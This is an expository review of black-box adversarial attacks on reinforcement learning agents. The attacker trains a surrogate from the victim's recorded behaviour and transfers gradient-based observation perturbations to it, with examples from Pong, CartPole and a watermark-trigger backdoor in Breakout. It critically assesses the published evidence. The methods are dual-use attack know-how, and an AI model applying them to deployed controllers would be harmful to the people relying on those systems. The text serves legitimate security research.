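# Attacking reinforcement learning agents through a copy built from their observed behavior

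## Why an attacker copies the victim first

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Most agents today are neural networks, so a small, deliberately chosen change to their input can make them act differently, just as it can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. An attacker who has the network's internal parameters can compute such a change directly. Many attackers don't have them, but they can still watch the agent they want to attack (the victim), train their own model to imitate it (the surrogate), find changes that mislead the surrogate, and feed those changes to the victim.

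### The agent and its task

CartPole, a standard exercise, is simple enough to illustrate the definitions. The *Cart Pole* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a library of practice tasks, describes a pole hinged to a cart on a frictionless track. The agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. At each step it reads four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tips past 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center, or 500 steps have passed, so the highest possible total reward is 500.

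Such a task is formally called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that give the probability of each next state and the reward. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the cart got there. Agents in practical use often see less than the full state, so Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, distinguish the state from the observation, which is what the agent receives. The attacks that follow depend on the difference between the two. If a false reading shows the pole one degree too far to the left, the real pole is unaffected until the agent pushes the cart the wrong way in response.

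A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. A trajectory is a recorded run of observations and actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, though training algorithms usually multiply each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The Q-function Q(s, a) gives the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. When the pole leans right, pushing right brings the cart back under it, so "right" should have the higher Q-value. A good Q-function therefore also provides a policy, which is to take the action with the highest Q-value.

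A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the Q-function. For CartPole, it takes four numbers as input and outputs two Q-values. Training moves each estimate toward r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In *The Faults in Our π∗s*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) explain two devices that stabilize training. A replay memory stores past steps and supplies them in random order, because consecutive steps are too similar to learn from well. A target network, Q̂, is a copy of the DQN that is updated only periodically, which keeps the training target from shifting every time the DQN changes. Other algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), train a network that outputs action probabilities directly.

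### Three ways to compute a misleading observation

An observation perturbation is a small vector η that the attacker adds to the observation x. The budget ε limits its size, most often by allowing no single number in the observation to move by more than ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

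η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the output it should give, and J for a loss that grows as the actual output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises with each input. The method keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With signs (+, −, −, −) in CartPole, the attacker would raise the reported cart position and lower the other three readings, each by ε.

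During an episode, there is no known correct action to use as y, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the action the victim already prefers. Raising the loss then pushes the victim away from that action. A DQN picks the action with the largest Q-value, and a tiny change in the input usually leaves that choice unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. So they passed the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into smoothly varying probabilities, and differentiated those. On four Atari games, an ε of 0.001 on pixel values between 0 and 1 cut the return by half or more in many cases. Storing the image in the usual 8 bits would erase a change that small.

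A small perturbation can be enough because its effects across the inputs add up. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. An Atari agent receives 28,224 pixel values at a time and a CartPole agent receives four numbers, so attacks on CartPole should need budgets that look large beside those for images. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, but noise can still do damage. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) found that small uniform noise alone hurt ordinary Atari agents badly, and they tested their attacks only on victims that had trained with noise. An attack result is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison to random noise.

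*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps of the same kind and brings the result back within the budget after each one. The Jacobian saliency method, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), computes the derivative of every output with respect to every input, then changes only the few inputs that most favor the attacker's chosen output.

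All three methods begin with a derivative of the network's output with respect to its input, which is calculated by working backward through the layers and multiplying by each layer's weights. A white-box attacker has those weights, but a black-box attacker sees only the four numbers that go into the CartPole agent and the action that comes out, such as "left". Changing one input slightly reveals little because the action rarely changes, and an attacker who can only observe the agent can't change its inputs at all.

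### Differentiating a stand-in

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got around this for image classifiers by training a network to reproduce the victim's answers and then differentiating that network. They called the network a substitute, though work on agents more often calls it a surrogate. Their victim was a digit classifier hosted by a company called MetaMind, which returned only a label for each image. They had the victim label 150 images of digits and trained a substitute on those labels. Next they shifted each image a small step in a direction to which the substitute's output was sensitive, had the victim label the new images, and trained again. Six rounds of this concentrated the queries in regions where the labels were most likely to change.

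The substitute classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, compared with 94.97% for the victim. Yet the victim misclassified 84.24% of the images made by applying the fast gradient sign method to the substitute. When the attackers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy fell to 67.00%, but the attack's success rate fell only to 78.72%. The attack could change each pixel by a large amount (ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1), though people could still read the digits. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) then reduced the number of queries to 800 and used a far simpler substitute, logistic regression. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the resulting images.

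The attack works because perturbations transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one model also changes the output of another. The fast gradient formula suggests why a mediocre copy can be enough. It uses only the signs of the gradient, so two networks that agree on the signs at some input produce the same perturbation there, whatever their weights. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, Papernot and colleagues measured this agreement between substitute and victim. A statistic that measures departure from independence was between 61,403 and 88,813 for their substitutes, compared with 596 for two random sign patterns. The agreement was strongest at the pixels in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and it grew during training. They offer this as an intuition and leave a formal treatment for later. By the same reasoning, a CartPole surrogate with every Q-value wrong could still serve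 the attacker if it got the four gradient signs right.

Even so, an attack made against one model does not always work on another. When Papernot and colleagues trained neural networks on separate portions of the same collection of digit images, images made against one network misled another at least 49% of the time. When they tested images across different types of model, the images misled the neural network between 0.82% and 38.27% of the time, depending on which model they were made against.

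### A copy of the victim, or another agent for the same task

An attacker with a simulator can train a fresh agent on the victim's task from rewards alone, without observing the victim, as Huang and colleagues did. Perturbations from an agent with the same training algorithm as the victim but a different random initialization did less damage than white-box ones. Those from an agent with a different algorithm did even less, but still cut the return significantly in most games.

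How well a newly trained agent stands in for the victim depends a good deal on which policy it learns. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compares policies trained with different algorithms for Hopper, a simulated robot. A policy trained with A2C failed on 98% of the adversarial states found against a PPO policy, while the PPO policy failed on only 13% of those found against the A2C policy. A task can have several good solutions, and a new agent may not learn the same one as the victim. One CartPole policy might hold the cart near the center while another lets it drift, and the two would respond differently to a false cart position.

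A surrogate trained on a victim's recorded behavior is meant to approximate the particular solution that victim learned. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) writes that an attacker who trains a model independently relies "somewhat on luck" for the attack to transfer, whereas mimicking the target raises the transfer rate because the copy learns where the target's decisions change. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), copying is powerful when the attacker can probe the target, because the attacker can choose inputs that locate the boundary between one answer and the next. An attacker who has only recordings cannot choose those inputs.

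In Atari games, it is less clear that copying the victim makes an attack more damaging. Inkawhich and colleagues trained a network to predict the victim's observed actions. Perturbations made with this copy did about as much harm in four games as those made with a new agent trained in the victim's own environment, but the copy did not require access to the simulator. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on other trained agents as stand-ins for the victim, and in Pong and Qbert it reached similar results with one stand-in or three.

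### What the attacker can see

Every attack of this kind assumes that the attacker can alter what the victim observes, but what the attacker can learn about the victim varies widely.

| Access | What reaches the attacker | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Passive logs | Observations and the actions the victim took | Training a surrogate to predict the actions |
| Rewards | The score after each step | Estimating which states are good for the victim, and timing the attack |
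| Action scores | The victim's Q-values or probabilities for all actions | Training a surrogate on how close each decision was |
| Query access | The victim's response to chosen inputs or environments | Probing where its decisions change |
| Simulator | A working version of the task | Training a fresh agent |
| Partial view | Some of the observation only | Training a surrogate on the visible part |

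In their 2015 paper, Papernot and colleagues compared attacks on models to codebreaking. An attacker who can query the model is like a codebreaker who picks the messages to encrypt, which is called a chosen-plaintext attack. Passive observation is closer to a known-plaintext attack, in which the codebreaker has only pairs of messages and ciphertexts that someone else produced. They suspected that recorded input-output pairs would mostly be useful in very large quantities. That was a guess about classifiers, and an agent gives an observer more to record because it produces a new pair at every step.

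Inkawhich and colleagues tested attackers with several combinations of access on Atari games. With observations and actions, they trained the action predictor just described, which gave the strongest attacks of any stand-in they tested. With observations and rewards, they trained a network to predict the victim's future reward, which generally needed a larger ε to do the same damage. With observations alone, they trained a network to predict the next frame, which did worse in most games. The exception was Breakout, where the next frame follows exactly from the current frame and the victim's move, so a network that learns to predict the frame in effect learns to predict the move.

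An outsider on a street would have only a partial view. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026), the attacker sees the queues and waiting times on one road into an intersection and the signal phase the controller chooses, and trains the surrogate on those. Some attacks fit the scheme less neatly. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) starts from prerecorded demonstrations of safe behavior and sends the victim no queries while it learns. It trains a surrogate policy while inferring what the demonstrations avoid.

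### Turning recordings into a surrogate

Behavior cloning is the plainest way to use passive logs. It treats each recorded observation oₜ as an input and the recorded action aₜ as the correct label, and trains a policy π̂ by ordinary supervised learning to minimize

−(1/N) Σ log π̂(aₜ | oₜ)

over the N recorded steps. This is the cross-entropy loss of any classifier, and it is small when the surrogate gives high probability to what the victim did. One full CartPole episode supplies 500 examples, each with four numbers and the label "left" or "right". If actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the surrogate predicts the number itself. Training needs neither rewards nor a simulator. Saleh and colleagues train their traffic surrogate with a version of this loss that weights the signal phases differently, and their black-box attacker differentiates only the surrogate.

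The labels don't show how close each choice was. A "left" that the victim barely chose looks the same in the log as a "left" it would choose under almost any observation, and an attacker would like to tell them apart. Action scores contain that information, but a cloned surrogate has to infer it from how the victim acts in similar situations.

Behavior cloning is a form of imitation learning, a family of methods that learn a task from recordings of an expert. Another form, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward the expert seems to pursue, which can then be used to train a policy. Roboticists often distrust plain cloning because a clone's small errors compound when it acts on its own. An attacker's surrogate has an easier task, since the victim still chooses the actions and the surrogate only has to supply a gradient at the observations the victim meets. However, as a successful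 attack proceeds, it drives the victim into situations the recordings never covered, where the surrogate is less able to supply a useful gradient.

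## The 2017 policy induction attack on a deep Q-network in training

A surrogate that keeps learning during the attack can follow the victim into situations that no earlier recording covered. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, used such a surrogate against a DQN that was still learning to play Pong. Their goal, which they call policy induction, was to make the victim learn a policy chosen by the attacker.

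### What the attacker knows and can change

The attacker knows the type and format of the victim's inputs, its reward function, and roughly how often it updates its target network Q̂, but not its architecture or weights. Behzadan and Munir add that an attacker without the reward function could estimate it by inverse reinforcement learning. The attacker can also guess at the architecture from the inputs, since an agent that takes images as input probably uses a convolutional network.

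For each transition during training, the attacker sees the observation s, the action a, the reward r and the next observation s′, and may change s′ before the victim receives it. In a video game, the attacker can alter any pixels within the budget ε but cannot change the score. Against a physical system, the attacker could rearrange objects or light part of the scene with a laser pointer. To change s′ in time, the attacker has to predict it, act faster than the victim samples its sensors, or delay the victim's input long enough to alter it.

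### The two phases

Before the victim starts training, the attacker trains a separate DQN on the same task with a different reward. The resulting adversarial policy, π_adv, gives the action the attacker wants the victim to take in any situation. The attacker also sets up a surrogate, which Behzadan and Munir call a replica, with random weights. Like the victim, the replica has a learning network, Q_S, and a target network, Q̂_S.

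Once the victim starts training, the attacker repeats a cycle:

1. Record s, a, r and s′, and hold back s′.
2. Look up a_adv = π_adv(s′), the action the adversarial policy would take next.
3. Find a perturbation η, within the budget, that makes a_adv the highest-valued action in Q̂_S(s′ + η, ·).
4. Train the replica on the altered transition by moving Q_S(s, a) toward r + γ max Q̂_S(s′ + η, a′).
5. Pass s′ + η to the victim.
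6. Every c steps, copy Q_S into Q̂_S, where c is the attacker's estimate of the victim's own update interval.

The published pseudocode leaves γ out of step 4 and adds η to s′ twice. Both look like slips.

The replica learns from the same transitions as the victim, by the same Q-learning rule. This differs from behavior cloning, which would train the replica to predict the victim's actions. The replica therefore resembles the victim only as far as two networks with the same experience arrive at similar Q-values, and Behzadan and Munir do not report how closely the replica matches the victim. The replica also has to track a victim whose weights keep changing. This difficulty disappears when the victim is fully trained, as in the 2019 follow-up by Behzadan and Hsu.

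### Why a false next observation corrupts learning

The victim's training target includes the value of the best next action, so its estimate for an action depends partly on the values assigned to actions in the next observation. Suppose the ball is rising, and the victim's target network assigns the next observation values of 0.5 for up, 0.3 for standing still and 0.2 for down. With no reward yet and γ = 0.99, the training target is 0.495. The attacker wants the paddle to go down, away from the ball. If the perturbation transfers from the replica to the victim and changes the values to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, the target rises to 0.594. Training then moves the victim's estimate for its last action toward this higher target, even though the increase comes from overvaluing a move away from the ball.

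At the next step the victim acts on the altered observation and, unless it is exploring at random, moves down. Its replay memory therefore fills with moves the attacker chose, each followed by another altered observation that can make the move look worthwhile. The victim seldom tries the better move, so it gathers little evidence that the attacker's choice is worse.

Behzadan and Munir go further and argue that suitable perturbations of s and s′ push the learned policy toward the attacker's action at s. The update rule does not guarantee this, because the attacker controls which action has the highest value at s′ + η, but not how high that value is. If the perturbation had produced values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, down would still have the highest value, but the target would fall to 0.198 and the previous move would look worse. The attack also leaves the rewards unaltered, so when the victim loses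 a point, the reward of −1 still lowers the value of whatever the victim just did. Only an experiment can show whether the false targets outweigh the true rewards.

The attack also needs a victim that mostly follows its own Q-values. A DQN starts by acting at random and does so less as training continues, so early on the attacker can distort the targets but can't steer the actions. As a possible defense, Behzadan and Munir suggest letting the agent raise its rate of random actions again when its performance drops.

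### The Pong experiments

The victim received four stacked grayscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels each, or 25,600 numbers, and chose whether to move up, move down or stay still. Its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while the game went on. Without an attack, it needed about 1.5 million steps, or 16 hours on a rented server, to win 51% of the time against a simple rule-based opponent. After two weeks of training, it won more than 80% of the time.

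Behzadan and Munir first tested whether an attacker with the network's weights could mislead it. They saved copies of the victim's target network at intervals during training and drew 100 pairs of consecutive observations from its replay memory. They then perturbed the second observation in each pair to make the network prefer a randomly chosen action other than its current best one. The Jacobian saliency method succeeded every time, at every stage of training. The fast gradient sign method used a fixed perturbation budget, and its success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 further observations, which would come to 15 points over 1.5 million steps. The paper does not give the budget or the number of pixels the saliency method changed, so the rates do not show which method is more effective for a given size of change.

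To test transfer, they trained a second network on the same replay memory, with a similar architecture but different random starting weights. More than 70% of the perturbations from each method also affected this network. The test gave the second network close to the best conditions a surrogate could have. An attacker who sees every transition could store the same memory but, under the threat model, would not know the architecture. The replica in the pseudocode also learns from each transition only once, as it arrives, while the second network could learn from the whole memory.

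The 70% figure also measures a weaker effect than the attack requires. Policy induction requires the victim to prefer the particular action the attacker picked, but a perturbation could "affect" the second network by pushing it to the other wrong action. Two separately trained networks will also disagree on some unaltered observations, and without knowing how often they do, it is hard to say how much of the 70% the perturbations caused.

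For the full attack, Behzadan and Munir took the adversarial policy from a DQN they had trained on the negative of the game score, so the attacker's goal was to make the victim lose. The attacker trained the replica on the victim's observations and applied the saliency method to it to compute each perturbation. The victim's reward quickly fell below that of an unperturbed DQN, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) also describes this experiment and reports the two agents' rewards diverging at 12 epochs. In their 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir write that the victim reached an always-losing policy in almost as many steps as normal training takes to reach its best performance.

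A reward curve can't show what the victim learned, because the perturbations continued throughout and, as Huang and colleagues found, even a well-trained agent loses when an attacker falsifies its observations. To check whether the policy itself was bad, the experimenters would have had to stop the victim's training, remove the perturbations and watch it play. Even then, losing would have been weak evidence of an induced policy, because a Pong agent that has learned nothing also loses. A more distinctive goal, such as keeping the paddle in the top half of the screen, would have distinguished an induced policy from generally poor play.

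The 2017 experiment also lacked a random-noise baseline. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) later found that adversarial perturbations often beat noise only marginally against trained agents. The Pong attacker could also alter all four frames in a stacked observation, although a victim that stacks its own frames would already have three of them stored. Zhao and colleagues rule out changing stored frames in their own attack.

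The experiments show that DQNs are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations during training and that many of these perturbations transfer to a closely matched network. The evidence that the victim learned the attacker's policy is much weaker.

### How later authors classify the attacker's access

Most later authors call this a black-box attack, but they disagree about what the attacker knows. In their own survey, Behzadan and Munir classify it as black-box but say the attacker knows the reward function, the training algorithm and the architecture, and has complete access to the training environment. Later in the survey, they say the attacker does not know the architecture, which matches the original paper.

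In their table, Zhao and colleagues list the attacker as knowing the training algorithm and the environment but not the network's weights or structure. In their text, however, they describe the attacker as periodically sampling the victim's parameters and architecture. That description probably comes from the preliminary test, in which Behzadan and Munir saved copies of the victim's network to attack it directly. In the full attack, Behzadan and Munir computed the perturbations on the replica.

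In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xiao, Peng and colleagues also call the attack black-box and say it uses the fast gradient sign method, though the full Pong attack used the saliency method. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a 70% success rate for the attack in a black-box setting. That rate comes from the two-network transfer test, not from the attack on the learning victim. Under the survey's definitions, an attacker with limited knowledge who builds a surrogate and relies on transfer is "gray-box", while a black-box attacker can only query the system.

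The attack seems better described as gray-box, because the attacker needs the victim's rewards as well as its observations and actions, and must be able to alter its input in real time. The attacker also needs a working version of the task. Inkawhich and colleagues object that black-box attacks which train a surrogate agent unrealistically assume unlimited access to the environment. In the Pong attack, the attacker needs that access mainly to train the adversarial policy, since the replica can learn from the victim's own transitions. An attacker without a simulator could still train the replica, but would need some other way to decide which action to induce.

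### Later attacks on agents in training

Behzadan and Munir ran part of the missing test within the year. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), they perturbed DQNs during training and then measured how they played on clean observations. This attacker had the victim's weights and used the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation budget of 0.004. The attack began when the victim's return was at or near its best, and it altered each observation with a fixed probability.

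In Pong and Breakout, victims that received perturbations on 80% or 100% of observations did not recover during the experiment. They played badly even on clean observations, which shows that the attack had damaged what they had learned. It remained unclear whether an attacker can choose the replacement policy, because these perturbations aimed only to make the victim take some wrong action.

At 20% and 40%, the return fell steadily to a low point and then recovered. The recovered agents played almost as well as unattacked ones on clean observations and withstood later attacks better, so an attacker who can reach only some of the observations may make the victim more robust. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery starts once the replay memory holds enough altered observations for random samples to represent them. The unaltered score must also help, since it lets the victim learn which actions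 earn points when the screen looks slightly wrong.

In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) retested the replica-based attack on three Atari games, again starting it when learning was near convergence. They compared ordinary DQNs with NoisyNets, which explore by adding noise to their own weights. The attack degraded both types, but the NoisyNets resisted it much better. They suggest that randomness in the weights makes perturbations transfer less well from a replica. In the white-box experiments, however, the performance of NoisyNets fell further than that of ordinary DQNs under partial attack, although it recovered sooner. NoisyNets also did worse when attacked after training.

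Kos and Song (2017) provide better evidence that noise alone does not explain the damage. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, they attacked Pong agents trained with A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. Behzadan and Munir class this as a white-box training-time attack and report that fast-gradient perturbations degraded performance significantly more than random ones. Recomputing the perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between did almost as much harm as computing a new one for every frame. This would ease the timing problem for an attacker who has to act between frames.

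*Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) gave the clearest demonstration that altered observations can teach an agent a chosen behavior. The researchers trained PPO agents that played normally until they met a trigger chosen by the attacker. Their method, gradient alignment, alters training observations so that the resulting weight update points in the same direction as one that would teach the unwanted action. One trigger was a striped watermark over a quarter of the Breakout screen. The attacker altered 5% of the training data, by at most 8 on a color scale of 0 to 255. When the watermark appeared, the trained agents chose the attacker's action with an average probability of at least 97%, whichever of the four actions the attacker had picked. Without the watermark, they still played well. These probabilities directly measure what the agents learned, which the Pong reward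 curve could not do.

The attacker in that experiment had the victim's weights. When Foley and colleagues computed the alterations on a separate agent instead, the attack failed. Even with all the training data altered at the same budget, the victim gave the desired action a probability of 0% in each of four Breakout trials. They describe these as initial experiments, and matching another network's weight updates is probably harder than matching the signs of its input gradients. The failure therefore does not overturn the transfer result in Pong, but the case for inducing a chosen policy through a surrogate still rests on that one reward curve.

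Other attackers corrupt the reward itself, as in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Corrupting the reward removes the accurate signal that works against an observation attack, but it may only slow learning. Behzadan and Munir describe an attack by Han and colleagues that flipped the sign of the reward in up to 5% of the experiences at each training step. The victim still learned the best actions given enough time.

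## Learning a surrogate from a few thousand recorded steps

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) attacked CartPole agents that had already finished training. They recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of each victim's play, which is two, five or ten full episodes if the victim never drops the pole. They trained a surrogate from each recording and used it in two attacks. In the timing attack, a second agent learns when to disturb the victim. In the gradient-sign attack, the attacker computes perturbations on the surrogate and adds them to the victim's observations.

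The three victims were trained with different kinds of algorithm. The DQN agent learned Q-values over 100,000 steps. The A2C agent learned a policy and an estimate of each state's value over 500,000 steps. The third agent trained for a million steps with PPO2, a version of PPO. A companion paper, *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019), reports these settings and develops the timing attack for an attacker with full access to the victim.

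The attacker in the copying experiments does not know the victim's weights but has a working copy of the environment. Each recorded step includes the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation.

### Turning recorded actions into action values

A behavior clone would predict "left" or "right", but the timing attack calls for a Q-function. To get one, Behzadan and Hsu used a method that Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, DQfD for short. Hester and colleagues had in mind systems such as data centers, where logs from an earlier controller exist but an accurate simulator does not. The network first trains on the logs alone, then continues learning by acting. Its loss during the first phase has four terms:

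J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁ J_n(Q) + λ₂ J_E(Q) + λ₃ J_L2(Q)

The λs set the weight of each term. J_DQ is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the standard one-step DQN target, except that the network in training selects the best next action and the target network supplies its value. This change reduces Q-learning's overestimation. J_n is the same except that its target adds up ten recorded rewards before using an estimated value, so information about later steps reaches earlier ones sooner. J_L2 penalizes large network weights, because a network can easily overfit a small recording.

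J_E, the margin term, is where the victim's choices come in:

J_E(Q) = max_a [Q(s, a) + ℓ(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the action the victim took, and ℓ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the victim pushed right, and the surrogate assigns a value of 10.3 to right and 10.0 to left. Adding 0.8 to the value of left gives 10.8, which exceeds 10.3 by 0.5, so the loss is 0.5. Training widens the gap until right leads by at least 0.8 and the loss is zero.

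The one-step and ten-step terms need the margin term because a log shows only one action for each observation, so the data don't show what the other action is worth. An untrained network might value the unrecorded "left" at 30 and the recorded "right" at 12. The target for the previous step would then use the 30 and be 30.7, and later updates would spread the error to earlier steps. The margin term prevents this by pushing the value of the unrecorded action below that of the recorded one. When Hester and colleagues removed it in two Atari games, the agents started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step term lowered the initial scores nearly as much.

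The resulting Q-values are less informative than they look. The margin term sets the same gap of 0.8 whether the victim's choice was obvious or nearly even. CartPole also gives a reward of 1 at every step, so a recording in which the pole never falls has no example of failure. With γ = 0.99, the one-step and ten-step terms then push the value of every recorded action toward about 100, while the margin term keeps the other action at least 0.8 lower. The resulting Q-function is little more than a classifier of left and right, and the surrogate has to play the game itself to learn what makes the pole fall.

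### Learning when to disturb the victim

Another DQN carries out the timing attack. At each step it either leaves the victim alone or disturbs it, in which case the victim takes the action to which the surrogate assigns the lowest value. Each disturbance lowers the attacker's reward by 1. At the end of the episode the attacker receives the reward the victim failed to collect, so it does best by toppling the pole quickly with few disturbances.

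Behzadan and Hsu measure the damage as regret, the victim's normal return minus its return under attack. The highest regret they report is 492, at which the victim lasts eight steps. Each cell in the table below gives the average regret, then the average number of disturbances per episode. The last column, from the companion paper, covers an attacker who uses the victim's own values instead of a surrogate's.

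| Victim | 1,000 recorded steps | 2,500 recorded steps | 5,000 recorded steps | Victim's own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 486.37 / 10.55 | 488.12 / 8.09 | 490.73 / 7.12 | 491.15 / 6.95 |
| A2C | 487.21 / 6.23 | 487.64 / 8.73 | 490.88 / 8.48 | 488.16 / 8.71 |
| PPO2 | 477.61 / 7.31 | 487.23 / 7.76 | 490.23 / 8.73 | 490.47 / 7.72 |

Behzadan and Hsu conclude that 1,000 observations are enough for an efficient attack, though attacks become less efficient with fewer observations. However, they assume that every disturbance succeeds. The attacking agent chooses an action and the victim takes it, so the attacker doesn't have to find a false observation that would produce that action. The table therefore shows how many forced mistakes it takes to drop the pole, but not whether an attacker could use a surrogate to cause them.

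This attack also makes very little use of the surrogate. CartPole has two actions, so the lowest-valued one is the one the surrogate would not choose. The size of the difference in value does not affect the attacking agent's reward. In the companion paper, the attacking agent's input includes the action the victim is about to take, so the attacker can call for the opposite push without a surrogate. A game with more actions would have been a better test, because the attacker would need to know which of several wrong moves does the most harm.

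Regret is a poor scale for comparing these attacks because almost any interference with CartPole produces a high number. Liu (2019), in *Simulating the CartPole environment*, ran 10,000 episodes with random actions and got an average return of 22.25. *Emergent Models* (2026) gives a similar range, 20 to 25. A victim acting at random would therefore have a regret of about 478, which is what the weakest attack in the table achieved and only 14 points below the maximum.

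The effect of data is easier to see in how long the pole stayed up, taking 500 steps as the normal return. Each increase in data shortened the episode for all three victims. With 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 recorded steps, the DQN victim lasted 13.6, 11.9 and 9.3 steps, the A2C victim 12.8, 12.4 and 9.1, and the PPO2 victim 22.4, 12.8 and 9.8.

The number of disturbances did not vary consistently with recording size. Against the DQN, it rose as the recording shrank, as expected of a less efficient attack. Against A2C and PPO2, the attackers with 1,000 steps used fewer disturbances than those with 5,000. Against A2C, the attacker whose surrogate was trained on 5,000 steps also caused more regret with fewer disturbances than the attacker who had the victim's own values. Behzadan and Hsu had to derive those values from the A2C agent's estimates of how good each state is, and inaccurate estimates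 may explain the result. The difference may also be due to chance, since training the same agent twice can give different results. The difference in regret is 2.7 points, about as large as most of the differences between recording sizes, and the tables include no measure of spread.

A limit on the number of disturbances would have made the comparison more informative. In the companion paper, regret reached 462.5 for the DQN, 268.2 for PPO2 and 224 for A2C when the attack used the victim's own values and at most five disturbances. Those figures are high enough that a poor surrogate could do much worse than a good one, but Behzadan and Hsu did not report the surrogate-based attack under that limit.

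It is also unclear whether the timing attack can work from recordings alone. As described, the procedure trains the attacking agent against the victim's policy in the victim's training environment, so the attacker needs query access to run the victim through many practice episodes. An attacker without that access could practice on the surrogate instead, but the result would depend much more on how well the surrogate imitates the victim.

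### Showing the victim perturbations made for the surrogate

The gradient-sign attack does test whether perturbations transfer. At each step, Behzadan and Hsu applied the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate with ε = 0.01. If the altered observation changed the surrogate's action, they presented it to the victim, and they counted a successful transfer if the victim's action changed too. Because this compares the victim's actions with and without the perturbation, ordinary disagreements between the two networks don't inflate the count, whereas they could have in the 2017 Pong test. The table gives the average number of transfers per 500-step episode over 100 episodes, and that number as a share of steps.

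| Victim | 1,000 recorded steps | 2,500 recorded steps | 5,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.30 (0.7%) | 78.19 (15.6%) | 175.11 (35.0%) |
| A2C | 21.58 (4.3%) | 151.47 (30.3%) | 156.44 (31.3%) |
| PPO2 | 74.71 (14.9%) | 112.96 (22.6%) | 173.94 (34.8%) |

For all three victims, more attacks transfer when the surrogate is trained on more data, which is the paper's best evidence that the recordings matter. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the increase to a smaller gap between the surrogate's training data and the victim's. At 5,000 steps the victims look about equally vulnerable, but at 1,000 the DQN is far harder to mislead than the others, though one might have expected it to be the easiest because the surrogate is itself a kind of DQN. However, each cell comes from a single surrogate, so the averages over 100 episodes do not show how much results would vary between surrogates trained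 on the same recording.

A transfer rate is usually the number of successful transfers divided by the number of perturbations that misled the surrogate. Behzadan and Hsu do not report the second number, so the shares are not transfer rates in this sense. The DQN surrogate trained on 1,000 steps might have produced hundreds of perturbations that failed against the victim, in which case it predicted the victim's behavior poorly. It might also have produced only four or five, nearly all of which worked. The surrogate would then be a good predictor of the victim's behavior that was hard to mislead with so small a change.

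An ε of 0.01 is a noticeable error in this game. For the pole's angle, it means 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree, and the episode ends at 12 degrees. According to Gymnasium, all four readings start within 0.05 of zero. A good player keeps the pole close to upright and keeps switching between left and right, so it is often near the point where an error of half a degree can reverse its choice.

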